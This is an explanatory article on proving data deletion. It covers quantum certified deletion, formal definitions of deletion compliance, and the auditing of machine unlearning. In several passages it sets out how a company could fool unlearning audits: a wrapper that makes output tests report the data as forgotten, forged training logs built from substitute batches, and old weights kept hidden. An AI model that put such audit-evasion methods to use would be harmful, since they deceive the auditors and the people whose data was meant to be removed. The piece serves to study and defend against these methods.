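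Unlike an ordinary file, an unknown quantum state cannot be copied perfectly, because the laws of physics prevent it. In Broadbent and Islam's scheme, Alice stores random bits in many particles, preparing each in one of two ways that Bob cannot tell apart. Some particles hold the bits that disguise her message, and the others serve as checks. Measuring a particle in the way that matches its preparation reveals its bit, while measuring it in the other way gives a random answer and destroys the bit.

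To delete the message, Bob measures every particle as if it were a check and sends Alice the results. She compares his results for the real checks with her own record. If the two match, she knows that he has almost certainly destroyed the bits he would need to read the message.

Bob could try to cheat by measuring some particles in the other way, to save the bits that disguise the message. If half of the particles are checks, half of those he picks will be checks on average, and he will get half of these wrong. Each attempt therefore has a one-in-four chance of exposing him. With 100 particles, his chance of escaping detection is

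(3/4)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹³

or about one in three trillion. Broadbent and Islam's proof also covers more sophisticated ways of cheating and allows for some errors in the equipment.

Alice must receive the results before Bob gets the key. If Bob had the key while he still held the particles, he could read the message without disturbing them and still produce a convincing proof of deletion.

The scheme can therefore prove that someone has given up the chance to read a message, but not that he has forgotten a message he has already read or kept no copy of it. The former partner has already seen the photograph, and once a phone can display it, it is ordinary data that he can copy, however it reached him.

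Certified deletion might help someone who wants a company to store a photograph without ever seeing it. *Quantum Encryption with Certified Deletion, Revisited* (2021) describes a user who uploads encrypted data to a quantum cloud server, and extends the method to public-key encryption, which doesn't require the sender and recipient to share a secret key first. According to *Quantum Proofs of Deletion for Learning with Errors* (2022), some later schemes keep the message hidden after deletion even from someone who gains unlimited computing power. But the company would need a quantum memory that kept the particles intact until the user asked for deletion.

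### What counts as honouring a deletion request?

Even an honest service needs to know what it must do to comply with a deletion request, especially if it has already shown the data to other people.

Garg and colleagues compare what happened with an imaginary world in which the user never uploaded anything. After deletion, the service's memory and everything other people have received from it must look almost the same in both. A service fails this demanding standard if it stores files side by side and deleting one leaves a gap, because the gap shows that a file existed and how big it was. A public forum could never comply, since its visitors see what users post.

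Garg and colleagues also offer a weaker version for services that pass data to others, such as a small storage company that rents space from a larger one. The small company must forward deletion requests, and its guarantee holds only if the larger company deletes the data too. If the larger company ignores a request and a copy survives as a result, the small company has still complied.

*Deletion-Compliance in the Absence of Privacy* (Godin and Lamontagne, 2022) drops the requirement that the data stay secret before deletion. Its definition, as summarised in *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026), says it must be possible to reconstruct the service's memory from what everyone else has seen. A forum that had shown the photograph to the public could apparently keep its own copy, because that copy reveals only what visitors have already seen.

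Cohen, Smith and colleagues (2022) define deletion-as-control in *Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten*. A service may use someone's data freely until she asks for deletion. After that, what other people sent the service must be enough to explain everything left in its memory, as if she had never used it. The forum must delete the photograph the woman uploaded, even if thousands of people have seen it, but it may keep a copy that another user reposted.

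| Definition | The forum's copy of her upload | Another user's repost on the forum | A copy the forum gave to another company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues, main version | Forum must delete it | Forum should never have shown the original | Forum should never have shared it |
| Garg and colleagues, weaker version | Forum must delete it | No guarantee unless that user also deletes it | Other company must delete it on request |
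| Godin and Lamontagne | Forum can apparently keep it if it was public | Forum may keep it | Not covered |
| Deletion-as-control | Forum must delete it | Forum may keep it | Not covered |

These definitions are about data that people upload themselves, so they don't fit intimate images well when somebody else posted them. The American and British removal rules, however, can require the forum to remove copies no matter who uploaded them.

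Deleting one person's data can also expose someone else's. Suppose five users are 21, 25, 30, 34 and 40, and a website publishes their median age, 30. If the oldest user asks for deletion and the website then publishes the lower of the two middle ages, the new figure is 25, which is another user's age. Cohen, Kohen and colleagues prove that for some tasks, someone who controls a small number of records can reconstruct nearly the whole dataset by deleting those records one at a time and watching the results change. This can happen even if the service recomputes its results perfectly after every deletion.

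### Can an outsider verify that a model has forgotten?

The company that trained its image generator on the woman's photograph faces a similar problem of proof. Outsiders can most easily check the model's output, but the company controls that too. In *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026) built a program that recognises the exact pictures someone has asked to delete and gives the answer for a similar picture that was never in the training data. The classifier behind the program doesn't change. This trick and a related one fooled output-based tests about 97 per cent of the time.

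Zhou and colleagues propose comparing the model's internal numbers before and after unlearning. A real deletion should change how the model processes the deleted pictures more than how it processes similar pictures it was meant to keep. This method rejected more than 99 per cent of the fakes. But the auditor has to run both models on a system that reports their internal numbers accurately, and the company could still submit one model for the audit and offer another to the public.

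A test may also find nothing because the model had memorised little to begin with. *Can You Delete a Year of Market Data?* (2026) compares financial models trained with and without a particular year of data. When a model had memorised little from that year, even complete retraining made almost no measurable difference. If an audit finds no trace of the photograph, then, the company may have deleted it successfully, or it may have done nothing and the model had barely memorised the photograph.

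Inspecting a model's weights alone can't establish whether it was trained on a particular record either. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) show in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that training with or without the record can lead to the same weights. This is possible because each training step depends on the average effect of a batch of examples, and different batches can have the same average, just as 2 and 4 have the same average as 1 and 5.

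A company could provide a training log that lists the batch and resulting weights for each step. An auditor could then repeat some of the steps. But Thudi and colleagues point out that a dishonest company could keep the old model and rewrite the log, replacing every batch that contained the photograph with one that has nearly the same effect.

They tried this on a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, testing random replacement batches and keeping the one that produced weights closest to those in the log. With batches of 1,000 examples, the distance was only about 0.000001. It stayed below 0.0001 even when they drew the replacements from one-sixtieth of the data.

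A careful auditor might still notice a forged training step. Even an honest repeat of a step gives slightly different weights, because computers round numbers and may add them in a different order. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) measured these differences in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* and found that forged steps often deviated by several orders of magnitude more. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) gives a mathematical reason to doubt that forgery is easy, which is that under certain assumptions about the data, a random search is extremely unlikely to find a suitable replacement.

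Together, these results suggest that a strict audit would catch the known forgeries, but they do not rule out better ones. Suliman and colleagues suspect that finding a perfect replacement may be computationally infeasible even for simple models, but have not proved it.

### What auditing the training adds

Thudi and colleagues conclude that a company can prove unlearning only by showing how it trained the model. Preventing changes to the old log would not be enough, because the company could write a new one. They suggest combining verifiable computing with controls on where the data came from. In verifiable computing, the company proves which data it used at each step.

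A zero-knowledge proof could let the company do this while keeping its training data private. Such a proof shows that someone did a calculation correctly, without revealing the inputs. *zkUnlearner* (2025) describes such a system, with defences against two known forgery methods. *ZK-APEX* (2025) warns that proofs of full retraining take too much computation to be practical, and that a company could still undermine some earlier systems by choosing its training batches carefully.

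With a sound proof, the woman would no longer have to take the company's word that it had left her photograph out of the new model. The certificates for unlearning described earlier need this kind of check too, because they assume the company used the certified method.

A company's proof that it removed files from its training data would cover only the files that the auditor knew to exclude. If the data also contained a cropped copy of a photograph, the company could prove that it had removed the original and still train on the crop. The auditor would also need to search for altered copies using perceptual hashing, which makes errors.

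The company could also retrain honestly and keep the old weights on a hidden disk. The audit would show how the company made the new model, but not that it had destroyed the old one.

### Guarantees that depend on conditions

Each of these methods can prove something useful if its conditions hold. But none would help the lawyer prove that the former partner has no other copy, because he could view and copy the photograph long before she asked him to delete it.

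| What someone can establish | Conditions |
|---|---|
| A device holds almost none of its old data | The verifier knows the size of its whole memory, nobody has altered the hardware, and no other computer can answer in time |
| A company's system no longer holds the photograph | The hardware, software and log are trustworthy, and no copy left the system |
| Nobody can read the remaining encrypted copies | Nobody kept the key or a decrypted version, and the encryption remains secure |
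| A holder can no longer read a message sent in quantum form | He proved deletion before receiving the key |
| A service has honoured a deletion request | It follows the chosen definition honestly; under the weaker version by Garg and colleagues, recipients also delete their copies |
| A company trained a new model without a particular file | An auditor can verify the training procedure and the data used |
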